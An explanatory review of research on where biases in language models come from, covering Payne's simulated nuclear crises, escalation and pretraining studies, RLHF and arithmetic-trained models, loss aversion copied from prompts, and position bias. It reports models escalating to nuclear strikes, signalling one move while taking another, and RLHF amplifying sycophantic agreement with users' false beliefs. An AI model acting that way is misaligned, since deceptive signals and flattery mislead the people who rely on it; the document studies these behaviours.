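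The Qwen2.5 models cooperated more when the prompt described a game of indefinite length, but they kept contributing in the final round even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo infers that the models recognise a type of game and retrieve a way of playing it, without revising their beliefs about the other players. These 2024 models are fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Teo also cites a benchmark in which 25 models did stop cooperating in the last round.

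### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

These games leave out much of what makes a crisis difficult, such as threats, bluffs and accidents. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) included all three in a crisis simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

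In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement. It then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intended action and an actual action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne assigned each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. Territory shifted towards the side whose action had the higher value, in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. At nuclear levels, an action had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and only the side that took it was told of the accident.

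| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average size of forecasting error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average of actual minus forecast action | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Games at the level of tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
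| Games at the level of strategic nuclear threats or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Commentators have used the 95% figure for different events. In the paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 95%. Models also used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened strategic strikes in 76%. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents turned lesser actions into all-out attacks.

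Even the figure for tactical use needs some care. It covers the six highest options on the ladder, two of which are threats and not strikes. The design also makes a high figure likely. A player who picked blindly from the 30 options would choose one of those six on one turn in five. If two such players lasted 11 turns, the average length of a game with a deadline, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

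1 − 0.8²² ≈ 0.99.

The models chose those options less often than if they had picked at random. Payne counts 28 such choices that were followed by another turn, where the response could be observed. Even if every choice in the final turns was also one of these, the total would be 70 out of 658, or 11%. The 95% figure shows that the models were willing to consider nuclear strikes, but not that they favoured them.

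### Misreading the opponent

Because the models made a forecast before each move, Payne could compare the forecasts with what the opponent did. If the models had absorbed the hawkish biases that Kahneman and Renshon describe, they should have predicted too much aggression. Only Gemini did so on average. GPT-5.2 predicted too little, and Claude's errors almost cancelled out. All three models' training data presumably included much of the same literature about war, so the different directions of their errors count against a single bias inherited from it.

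The size of GPT-5.2's error is hard to interpret because the ladder's eleven conventional options span only 97 points, while a single step near the top can be worth 100. In 11% of its forecasts, GPT-5.2 was at least 200 points too low. Those misses alone account for at least 22 of the 43 points, so it seems to have made some very large errors and not just a steady small one. Payne also reports that when the models underestimated an opponent, they were off by 135 to 179 points on average. That average leaves out every overestimate, so even an unbiased forecaster would look too optimistic.

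Payne's main example of projection is GPT-5.2's reading of Claude. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had signalled. When they were higher, it went beyond its signals in 60 to 70% of cases, which Payne considers a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude had been trying to match its signals and failed. The CIA analysts who misjudged Khrushchev in 1962 made a similar mistake.

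However, Payne describes projection as occasional and gives examples without counting how often it happened. A few passages from 780,000 words of reasoning cannot show a systematic bias. In another passage, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would jump up the escalation ladder "when it suits them", which is close to Payne's reading of Claude.

Payne also finds that the models committed the fundamental attribution error by treating an opponent's accidental escalation as a sign of its intentions or character. But they could not see which escalations were accidents, and deliberate ones were common. Suppose an opponent deliberately escalates further than it signaled in 60% of its nuclear-level turns and does so by accident in 10%. Only one in seven of these escalations is then accidental (0.10/0.70), so the model is usually right to assume intent. The models also made such misunderstandings more likely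 because none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompt suggested that they consider disclosing their own accidents.

### Stated awareness of a bias

The models often described their own weaknesses accurately and then acted as before. In a game against itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then jumped to a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn. GPT-5.2 wrote in one game that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms", and continued to hold back while it lost.

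Gemini made a similar forecasting mistake. It noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strategic strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 issued a final nuclear warning that turn, and an accident escalated it to strategic nuclear war.

This resembles people's difficulty in correcting biases they know about. But Payne's prompts required the models to assess themselves every turn, so a sentence about overconfidence may just be a way of completing the task, with little connection to the choice that follows.

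*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models do not always act on information they have. It examined models' internal activity during games in which players lack some of the information. The models often held useful information about the game but did not reliably maintain it or consistently use it to choose an action. An analyst should therefore not assume that a model that mentions a bias has corrected for it.

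### Deadlines and unused concessions

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against the other models, and the median of its highest actions was 175, the value for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six games out of eight and the median rose to 900. Payne suggests that human feedback had taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this restraint, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

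Behaving differently under a deadline is a bias only if the deadline should not matter, and in these games the deadline did matter. In one scenario, whoever held more territory after turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike, and won. The move resembles escalation of commitment, but it was also a sensible gamble under the rules.

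The games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the briefing warned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and made success depend on "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the destruction of the regime. Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

The models never chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Their mildest action was returning their forces to their starting positions, which they did in 45 of 658 choices. Choosing at random would have produced about 175 concessions, so the mix of options cannot explain this result, though it might explain the 95%.

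Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concessions. A side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and the victory conditions gave no credit for avoiding war. Several briefings also warned that backing down would lead to further challenges or the loss of allies.

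Human players might have refused to concede under the same rules. Payne had no human players, so the study cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. The historical record is a poor substitute, because no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use. As Payne notes, this may reflect luck as well as restraint.

### Earlier crisis simulations

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had already found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Lamparth and colleagues nevertheless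 reported considerable overall agreement between the models' responses and the experts'.

The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But the comparison with experts is still important, because Payne's games can't show whether experts would also have refused to concede under the same rules. If they would have, the models' refusals would be evidence about the rules more than about the models.

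### The dispute over the cause of escalation

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes escalation in such games to the models' training text. The classic works of nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Herman Kahn and others, focus on threats, commitment and resolve. Strategists have written much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private discussions that probably never reach the training data.

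This version of the inheritance hypothesis does not require strategists to have reasoned badly. A model could learn a distorted picture of nuclear decisions from sound books and deliberate public threats because the more cautious discussions are missing from its training data.

Panda and Reddie offer this only as a plausible explanation and do not test it. They also misdescribe some of the evidence. They say that at least one side made nuclear signals in 95% of Payne's games, but Payne reports that this happened in every game. They also credit Payne with the idea that human feedback makes models eager to escalate, but Payne proposes that it held GPT-5.2 back.

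The training text alone does not easily explain the differences between Payne's three models, or why GPT-5.2's behaviour changed so much between scenarios. The strategy literature also includes warnings about escalation that the models could draw on. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack and de-escalated, but in another it recognised a dangerous spiral and escalated anyway.

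League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose that the cause lies in the objectives of the game. They had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a border dispute, in three versions of a crisis:

1. The players set their own goals. They avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations.
2. Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
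3. Red received an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms. The crisis escalated to nuclear use.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that their results cannot show which of the two explanations is right. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the players started without set goals, and they wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

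Even a few runs can provide some information. Suppose the first version had three independent runs. If nuclear use were as likely as in Payne's games (95%), the chance of seeing none would be 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, so the contrast with Payne's results is unlikely to be luck. But three runs would be too few to estimate the true rate in League and Dawson's game precisely. Even if that rate were 63%, the chance of seeing no nuclear use in three runs would be about 5% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

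The options players are shown could matter as much as their goal. Payne's models saw ten nuclear options every turn, a third of the list, while League and Dawson's players had to think of using nuclear weapons themselves. A list of options also defines which moves count as reasonable.

The explanations based on text and on goals are also compatible. The models' training presumably did not change between League and Dawson's three versions, so it cannot by itself explain why only the third led to nuclear use. But it could explain what a model does once it has a goal. A model told to win a territorial dispute may draw on writing about coercion, while a model without that goal may draw on writing about diplomacy. Researchers can change the goal or the menu with a new prompt, but to test Panda and Reddie's explanation directly they would have to change the text a model learns from.

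## What the training text contributes

The inheritance hypothesis is based on next-token prediction. If people usually write the biased answer after a certain kind of question, a model that predicts their text well will give that answer too.

Suppose that the training text includes many versions of the problem about the Cambodian fighter, and that seven out of ten writers ignore the base rate. If the model gives their answer a probability of p and the right answer 1 − p, its average loss on these passages is

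−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = 0.7. A model that had learned this text perfectly would ignore the base rate as often as the writers do. If it always gave its most probable answer, it would ignore the base rate every time. A model could therefore learn a bias from people and end up more biased than they are.

However, text records what people write, which can differ from what they think or do. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) mentions research in which pretrained models overrated rare actions relative to common ones, probably because writers leave out what is too ordinary to mention. Most people who write about the fighter problem are explaining it, so the right answer may appear in text more often than the wrong one. Anchored estimates must be especially hard to learn from text, since people seldom write down the irrelevant number that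 influenced them.

The seven early models that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested mostly made different mistakes from the ones people commonly make. If models simply copied people's answers, most of their mistakes should be the common human ones.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and the two sets of instructions that the models' developers had used for fine-tuning. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants. T5's set, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single question and answer. The experiment had four steps:

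1. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction set and on the other model's, which gave four combinations.
2. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change such things as the order of the training examples. This gave 12 models.
3. They scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues.
4. They checked whether a model's 32 scores were closer to those of models with the same pretraining or to those of models with the same instruction data.

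They measured this closeness with the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all models is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if the grouping is meaningless. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Only the result for pretrained models was statistically significant.

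A score of 0.104 is still low. Models with the same pretraining were on average 11% closer to each other than to models with different pretraining (a distance of 1.183 against 1.327). Models with the same instruction data were 4% closer (1.235 against 1.282). When Itzhak and colleagues compared the models by scenario instead of by bias, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, both significant. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but instruction data also had an effect.

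The relative importance of the two seems to vary between biases. The table shows scores averaged over the three seeds, where a positive score means a bias in the human direction.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
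| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Framing and belief bias depended on the pretrained model and hardly changed with the instruction data. Loss aversion depended mainly on the instruction data. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 had positive scores, and five of the six tuned on Flan had negative ones. With 32 biases tested, one such pattern could be due to chance. Confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were close to zero in every combination, so the experiment provides little evidence about where those two come from.

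The seeds alone could also make a large difference. The three versions of T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group.

Itzhak and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of conversations with ChatGPT. Comparing the models scenario by scenario gave a silhouette score of 0.096 when they were grouped by pretraining and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This agrees with the main result, but six models are too few to confirm it. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible grouping would come up by chance one time in ten.

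### Text and architecture changed together

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Song and colleagues cite that study for a narrower claim, that models inherit biases from patterns of human language in the pretraining text. The experiment can't establish this claim because it did not vary the text separately from everything else.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and training task as well as training text. In OLMo, each token can draw only on earlier ones, while T5 has one part that reads the whole question in both directions and another that writes the answer. OLMo learned to predict the next token, and T5 learned to fill in missing passages. Any of these differences could explain why the OLMo models resembled one another more than they resembled the T5 models.

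The replication reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B have similar architectures, and both learned to predict the next token, so their training text is a more plausible explanation for the difference between them. But their developers have not published that text, so outsiders cannot check whether it differs in ways that matter for these biases.

The biases were hardly visible before fine-tuning. On the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure outcomes) and belief bias, neither OLMo nor T5 scored above 0.09 after pretraining alone. After the developers' own fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 for belief bias on valid arguments and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which appears only once fine-tuning has taught the model to answer questions. This is plausible, but they only inferred the latent bias from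 the later results. The two architectures might instead respond differently to fine-tuning.

The method of fine-tuning also affected the scores. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Across the biases, their models' average scores correlated with those of the developers' versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which means the two sets of scores shared only about a quarter of their variation for OLMo and a third for T5. The developers' version of T5 scored 0.44 for framing, which is within the range of the OLMo models and far above the 0.11 average of the team's closest copies of it.

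All four pretrained models are also small and old, and training after pretraining now plays a much larger part in model development. In the seven newer models that Kraishan tested, four of the six biases leaned in the opposite direction from human biases. Pretraining may not dominate in these newer models as it did in the older ones.

### Changing the corpus

A better test would train copies of one architecture on different text and keep everything else the same. Itzhak and colleagues call this "costly and unrealistic", but other researchers have already trained and released such models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 of them, each with a billion parameters and a different training dataset. The study tested for social stereotypes rather than errors of judgement, so its results bear only indirectly on strategic reasoning.

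The tests use pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no overall preference.

Changing the training text had small and irregular effects. On one of the two tests, a model trained on the Dolma text collection scored 60.97% and a model trained on the DCLM collection scored 61.92%. Three mixtures of the two scored 61.82%, 61.40% and 63.49% as the share of DCLM rose, so the score did not rise or fall steadily with that share. Removing the Reddit posts from Dolma reduced gender stereotypes on both tests, but it raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other.

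Random variation could explain much of the 2.5-point gap between the highest and lowest of the five recipes. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds, and those models' scores on the same test had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. With that much variation, the highest and lowest of five models would typically be about 2 points apart.

The training text may still matter. All 25 recipes draw on large collections of human writing, mostly from the web, and all of these collections probably contain common stereotypes. To detect an effect, researchers may need to remove the stereotypes rather than swap one collection for another.

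Yahia and colleagues found more direct evidence of a link by counting words in the training text. For each pair of sentences, they calculated how much more often the two key words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(Italy, lazy) = log [P(Italy, lazy) / (P(Italy) × P(lazy))].

They then subtracted the same figure for "Italy" and "diligent". Models tended to favour the stereotyped sentence more strongly when this difference was larger in their own training text. The correlation was absent before training and became consistently significant after 2,000 steps in both OLMo 2 and an older model called Pythia.

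They also tracked the bias across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. Later training changed the overall score little. To see whether fine-tuning had altered the bias internally, they copied internal activity from pretrained models into their fine-tuned versions and vice versa. The copied activity restored the stereotyped preference about as well as the receiving model's own activity did, which suggests that fine-tuning largely preserved the internal processing behind the bias.

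Stereotypes are relatively easy for a model to inherit because it can learn them from which words appear together. Anchoring is harder to learn this way. A model that anchors is influenced by numbers it may never have seen in that context, so the training text would have to teach it a general habit. Escalation of commitment is also harder to learn from word associations because it depends on a sequence of decisions.

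Text can also teach models a general habit that is not a human bias. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) studies why models that have learned a fact about a named person may fail to recall the name from the description. The researchers sampled sentences about people from 16,400 Wikipedia articles and found that 76.9% of the valid ones had the person's name as their subject. A model trained on such text gets far more practice going from names to descriptions than the other way around. The researchers regard this as preliminary because measuring the effect would require the full training text or a new model trained from scratch.

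Nobody appears to have tested for anchoring, confirmation bias or escalation in models that differ only in their training text. The 25 released models would make such a study affordable, though models of this size may struggle with long scenarios. Yahia and colleagues found that early checkpoints often failed to give valid answers to multiple-choice questions, even when shown five examples. Researchers might have to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of asking it to choose.

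### Human-like choices without human prose

A model can also resemble people without being trained on anything they wrote. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a transformer with 10 million parameters on only a million lines of arithmetic. A typical calculation was 0.5 × 100 = 50, the expected value of a 50% chance of winning 100.

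The training data came in four versions. In one, all probabilities and amounts were equally common. In another, they were about as common as in everyday life, where small payments outnumber large ones and people talk more about very low and very high probabilities than about moderate ones. The other two were the same but with corrupted answers.

Zhu and colleagues then took gambles from a large experiment on people, entered them into the model as equations, and recorded its internal activity. They fitted a regression to see how well this activity predicted the share of people who chose each gamble.

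| Source of the prediction | Variation in human choices explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, everyday frequencies | 70.8% |
| Arithmetic model, equal frequencies | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, gambles described in words | 66.2% |
| Arithmetic model, everyday frequencies, corrupted answers | 61.4% |
| Arithmetic model, equal frequencies, corrupted answers | 57.5% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |
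| Arithmetic model before training | 21.0% |

The small model did better than prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of such choices, and slightly better than a language model thousands of times its size. When Zhu and colleagues reduced its internal representation of money to a single dimension, losses counted 1.4 times as much as equal gains. The model also distorted probabilities much as people do. These distortions were weaker in the models trained on the other three versions of the data.

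The small model never chose a gamble. Its activity was related to human choices through a regression fitted to those choices, so the experiment does not show that the model would behave like a loss-averse person. But the same regression applied to the untrained model explained only 21%, so most of the resemblance came from learning arithmetic.

Human life influenced the training data only through how often different numbers appeared. The equations contained no human decisions or mistakes to copy. If people and models both adapt to a world in which small sums are common, they may develop similar distortions independently. A large language model could have acquired some of its loss aversion this way, even though its training text also contains many examples of loss-averse people.

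### What fine-tuning and human ratings add

*Instructed to Bias*, an earlier study by Itzhak and colleagues, compared pretrained models with fine-tuned versions. One test of the certainty effect offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. A second version multiplies both chances by four, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option has the higher expected value in both versions, but many people switch to the $3,000 once it is certain.

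On this test, the pretrained version of GPT-3 scored 0.00, a version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and a later version also trained with human feedback scored 0.67. Instruction tuning raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.03 to 0.29. Belief bias on invalid arguments also rose across the three versions of GPT-3, from 0.04 to 0.55 and then 0.65. Lampinen and colleagues, however, found no consistent difference in belief bias between pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

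Fine-tuning may have revealed some of these biases rather than created them. When Itzhak and colleagues gave the pretrained Mistral a few unrelated questions and answers to show the format, its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. But the other pretrained models' scores stayed low. The comparison between versions of GPT-3 is also uncertain because OpenAI has not published everything it changed between them.

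Human ratings are another possible source of bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how they can make a model agree with a user's false belief. Developers first train a reward model, which learns from the ratings to give each answer a score r. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. In an idealised version of this process,

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

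where β is the strength of the training.

Training on raters' judgments can turn their slight preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a neighbour's troops are on exercise, and the model initially agrees 30% of the time. Raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user 60% of the time. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, the difference in reward between the two answers is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds that the model agrees by 1.5, so the model agrees 39% of the time with β = 1 and 76% of the time with β = 5.

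If the old probability of agreeing with the user's belief were zero, multiplying it by e^(βr) would leave it at zero. In this idealised process, ratings can therefore amplify a tendency that earlier training produced, but they can't create one. Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory on several models and sets of questions. Reward differences favouring agreement were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration.

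Reward models can also exaggerate or misread what raters want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of two answers contained technical jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list or similar structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and showed them to people and to models. Reward models trained on the full set disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across all five features, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer when the feature was strong (a correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model was more likely to prefer it (+0.36). The reward models seem to have learned to score features that sometimes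 accompany good answers as good in themselves. If so, later training could give a model a bias that its raters do not have.

These experiments concern agreement and style, which are easier to see in ratings than anchoring or confirmation bias. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists other human biases that could affect ratings, including risk aversion and giving extra weight to what comes first or last. It cites psychological research on people but does not measure how much of each bias a model acquires. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to ratings that are likely to be less rational, which would require a reliable way to recognise them.

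### Copying from the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih studied whether models copy a bias when they read about it. They gave GPT-4o the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion and then offered it a series of coin tosses. They measured λ, the weight it gave to losses relative to gains, in 100 separate sessions per condition.

| What GPT-4o read | λ in people, as reported | λ in GPT-4o |
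|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.09 |
| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| Full paper reporting strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.52 |
| Abstract reporting no significant loss aversion | 1.07 | 1.04 |

GPT-4o became much more loss-averse after reading that people are loss-averse, even though the paper described loss aversion as a bias. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, responded far less. Its loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.17 after it read the abstract that reported strong loss aversion.

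This result is partly due to the prompt, which included the instruction to answer "using only the information provided". A model given only text about loss-averse people might reasonably have interpreted this as a request to answer as those people would.

Another of their experiments omitted that instruction. The models read about an invented study of either 43 or 10,583 people, who were found to be either loss-averse or the opposite. After reading about loss-averse people, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.22 with the small sample and 1.26 with the large one, a difference that was not significant. Qwen's λ was 1.74 with both sample sizes.

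If a model was following the majority, the sample size should have affected its choices. In the invented study, about 60% of the participants refused a toss that could win $6 or lose $5. With 43 participants, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so as few as 45% of people in general might refuse. With 10,583 participants, the margin is about one point. The large study is therefore good evidence that most people would refuse, and the small study is very weak evidence.

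The models also misinterpreted what people's choices showed. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger sum, so this choice is no evidence that people prefer Tenits. GPT-4o concluded in every session that they did, and both models then tended to favour that currency in their own choices. The tendency weakened when following it would have halved their expected value.

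When someone uses a model to analyse a conflict, a background document about how leaders misjudged past crises could make the model more likely to repeat their mistakes, even if the document warns against them.

However, copying from the prompt is only indirect evidence about training. A prompt affects one conversation and does not change the model's parameters. It can also focus the model on a single paper, whereas pretraining mixes that paper with many others, including some that dispute it. A model could therefore readily follow a document in its prompt without having absorbed the same bias from its training text.

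The sessions in which GPT-4o read nothing are more informative about training. Psychologists and economists have written about loss aversion since 1979, often with estimates of λ around 2, and GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included much of that work. If the model had copied those reports during training as readily as it copied the abstract, its λ without a paper should have been close to 2, but it was 1.09. Fine-tuning may have weakened a bias that pretraining had produced, or the model may have calculated the expected values instead of following the reports. Testing the version of GPT-4o from before fine-tuning could help separate these explanations, but OpenAI has not released it.

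## What the architecture contributes

An untrained network has inherited nothing from human text, so any bias it has must come from its design. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) studied a 24-layer version of Alibaba's Qwen2 with random parameters, and measured how much a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens would alter the output at the last position. Tokens at the beginning and at the very end had about 100 times as much effect as those in the middle. In the pretrained version, they had about 1,000 times as much.

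Position bias means giving more weight to something because of where it appears in the prompt. Primacy is a preference for what comes first, and recency is a preference for what comes last.

### How early words gain influence

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, causal masking lets every word draw only on itself and the words before it. The effect is easiest to see with three words and equal attention, where each word draws equally on all the words it can see. After one layer:

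- Word 1 contains only itself.
- Word 2 is half word 1 and half word 2.
- Word 3 is one third of each, or 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33.

In the next layer, word 3 again takes a third from each position, but the positions now hold these mixtures. Its weights on the three original words become

word 1: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18 ≈ 0.61,

word 2: 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18 ≈ 0.28,

word 3: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 ≈ 0.11.

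Word 1 gains weight because every mixture includes it, while only one includes word 3. After a third layer, the weights are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. If the words were three intelligence reports, the first would count 5.5 times as much as the last after two layers, whatever the reports contained.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of attention layers with causal masking, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. This happens even when attention is unequal, as long as every visible token gets some weight, because a little of the first token then always gets through. Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it.

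Real networks also have positional encodings, which mark each token's position and usually work against this effect by favouring nearby tokens. For one common type, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token lies roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) places back, where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the preference for nearby tokens. With m = 0.5, that is about 31 places back in a 20-layer network and 62 in a 40-layer one, so adding layers still shifts influence towards the beginning.

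The three-word example also leaves out residual connections, which carry an unchanged copy of each word past every layer. If half of each word's content comes from this copy, the weights after two layers are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The middle word now has the least influence, as in Chowdhury's untrained network. But the last word's advantage fades with depth if the proportion stays at one half, because that word keeps two thirds of its own content in each layer, which leaves about 2% after ten layers.

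Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore measured how much each layer of a pretrained model adds to the copy. From these figures they predicted how much influence each position has, and they compared the predictions with measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection. Their average error was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 puts all the influence at the wrong end of the text. The error was 0.62 for a calculation without residual connections and 0.60 for one that fixed the proportion at one half.

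A trained network also learns to attend to relevant words, which can outweigh the effect of position. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured only influence and left its connection to mistakes for future work.

### How much position bias remains in current models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions four times, once with every right answer at A, once at B, once at C and once at D. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions with its thinking mode off.

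| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, and so did models that reasoned before answering. The examples made the smallest model's gap much wider, possibly because the correct answers in those examples were unevenly spread across the letters. Turning on DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode reduced the gap further.

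Li and colleagues also put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's place in the prompt. In earlier work, GPT-3.5's accuracy had dropped by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English differed by 2.1 points between its best and worst positions. Chance could account for some of that difference, since each position was tested with 500 questions and random variation alone would usually make some positions score higher than others.

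With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap on the multiple-choice questions was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese. A model's mask is the same in every language, so the mask alone cannot explain the difference. Training seems to teach models to compensate for position, and to do so better in some languages than others.

In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the order of evidence mattered much more when models had to search for it than when they received it all at once. A small order effect within one prompt therefore does not imply a small effect when a model chooses what to read.

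### Networks of other designs

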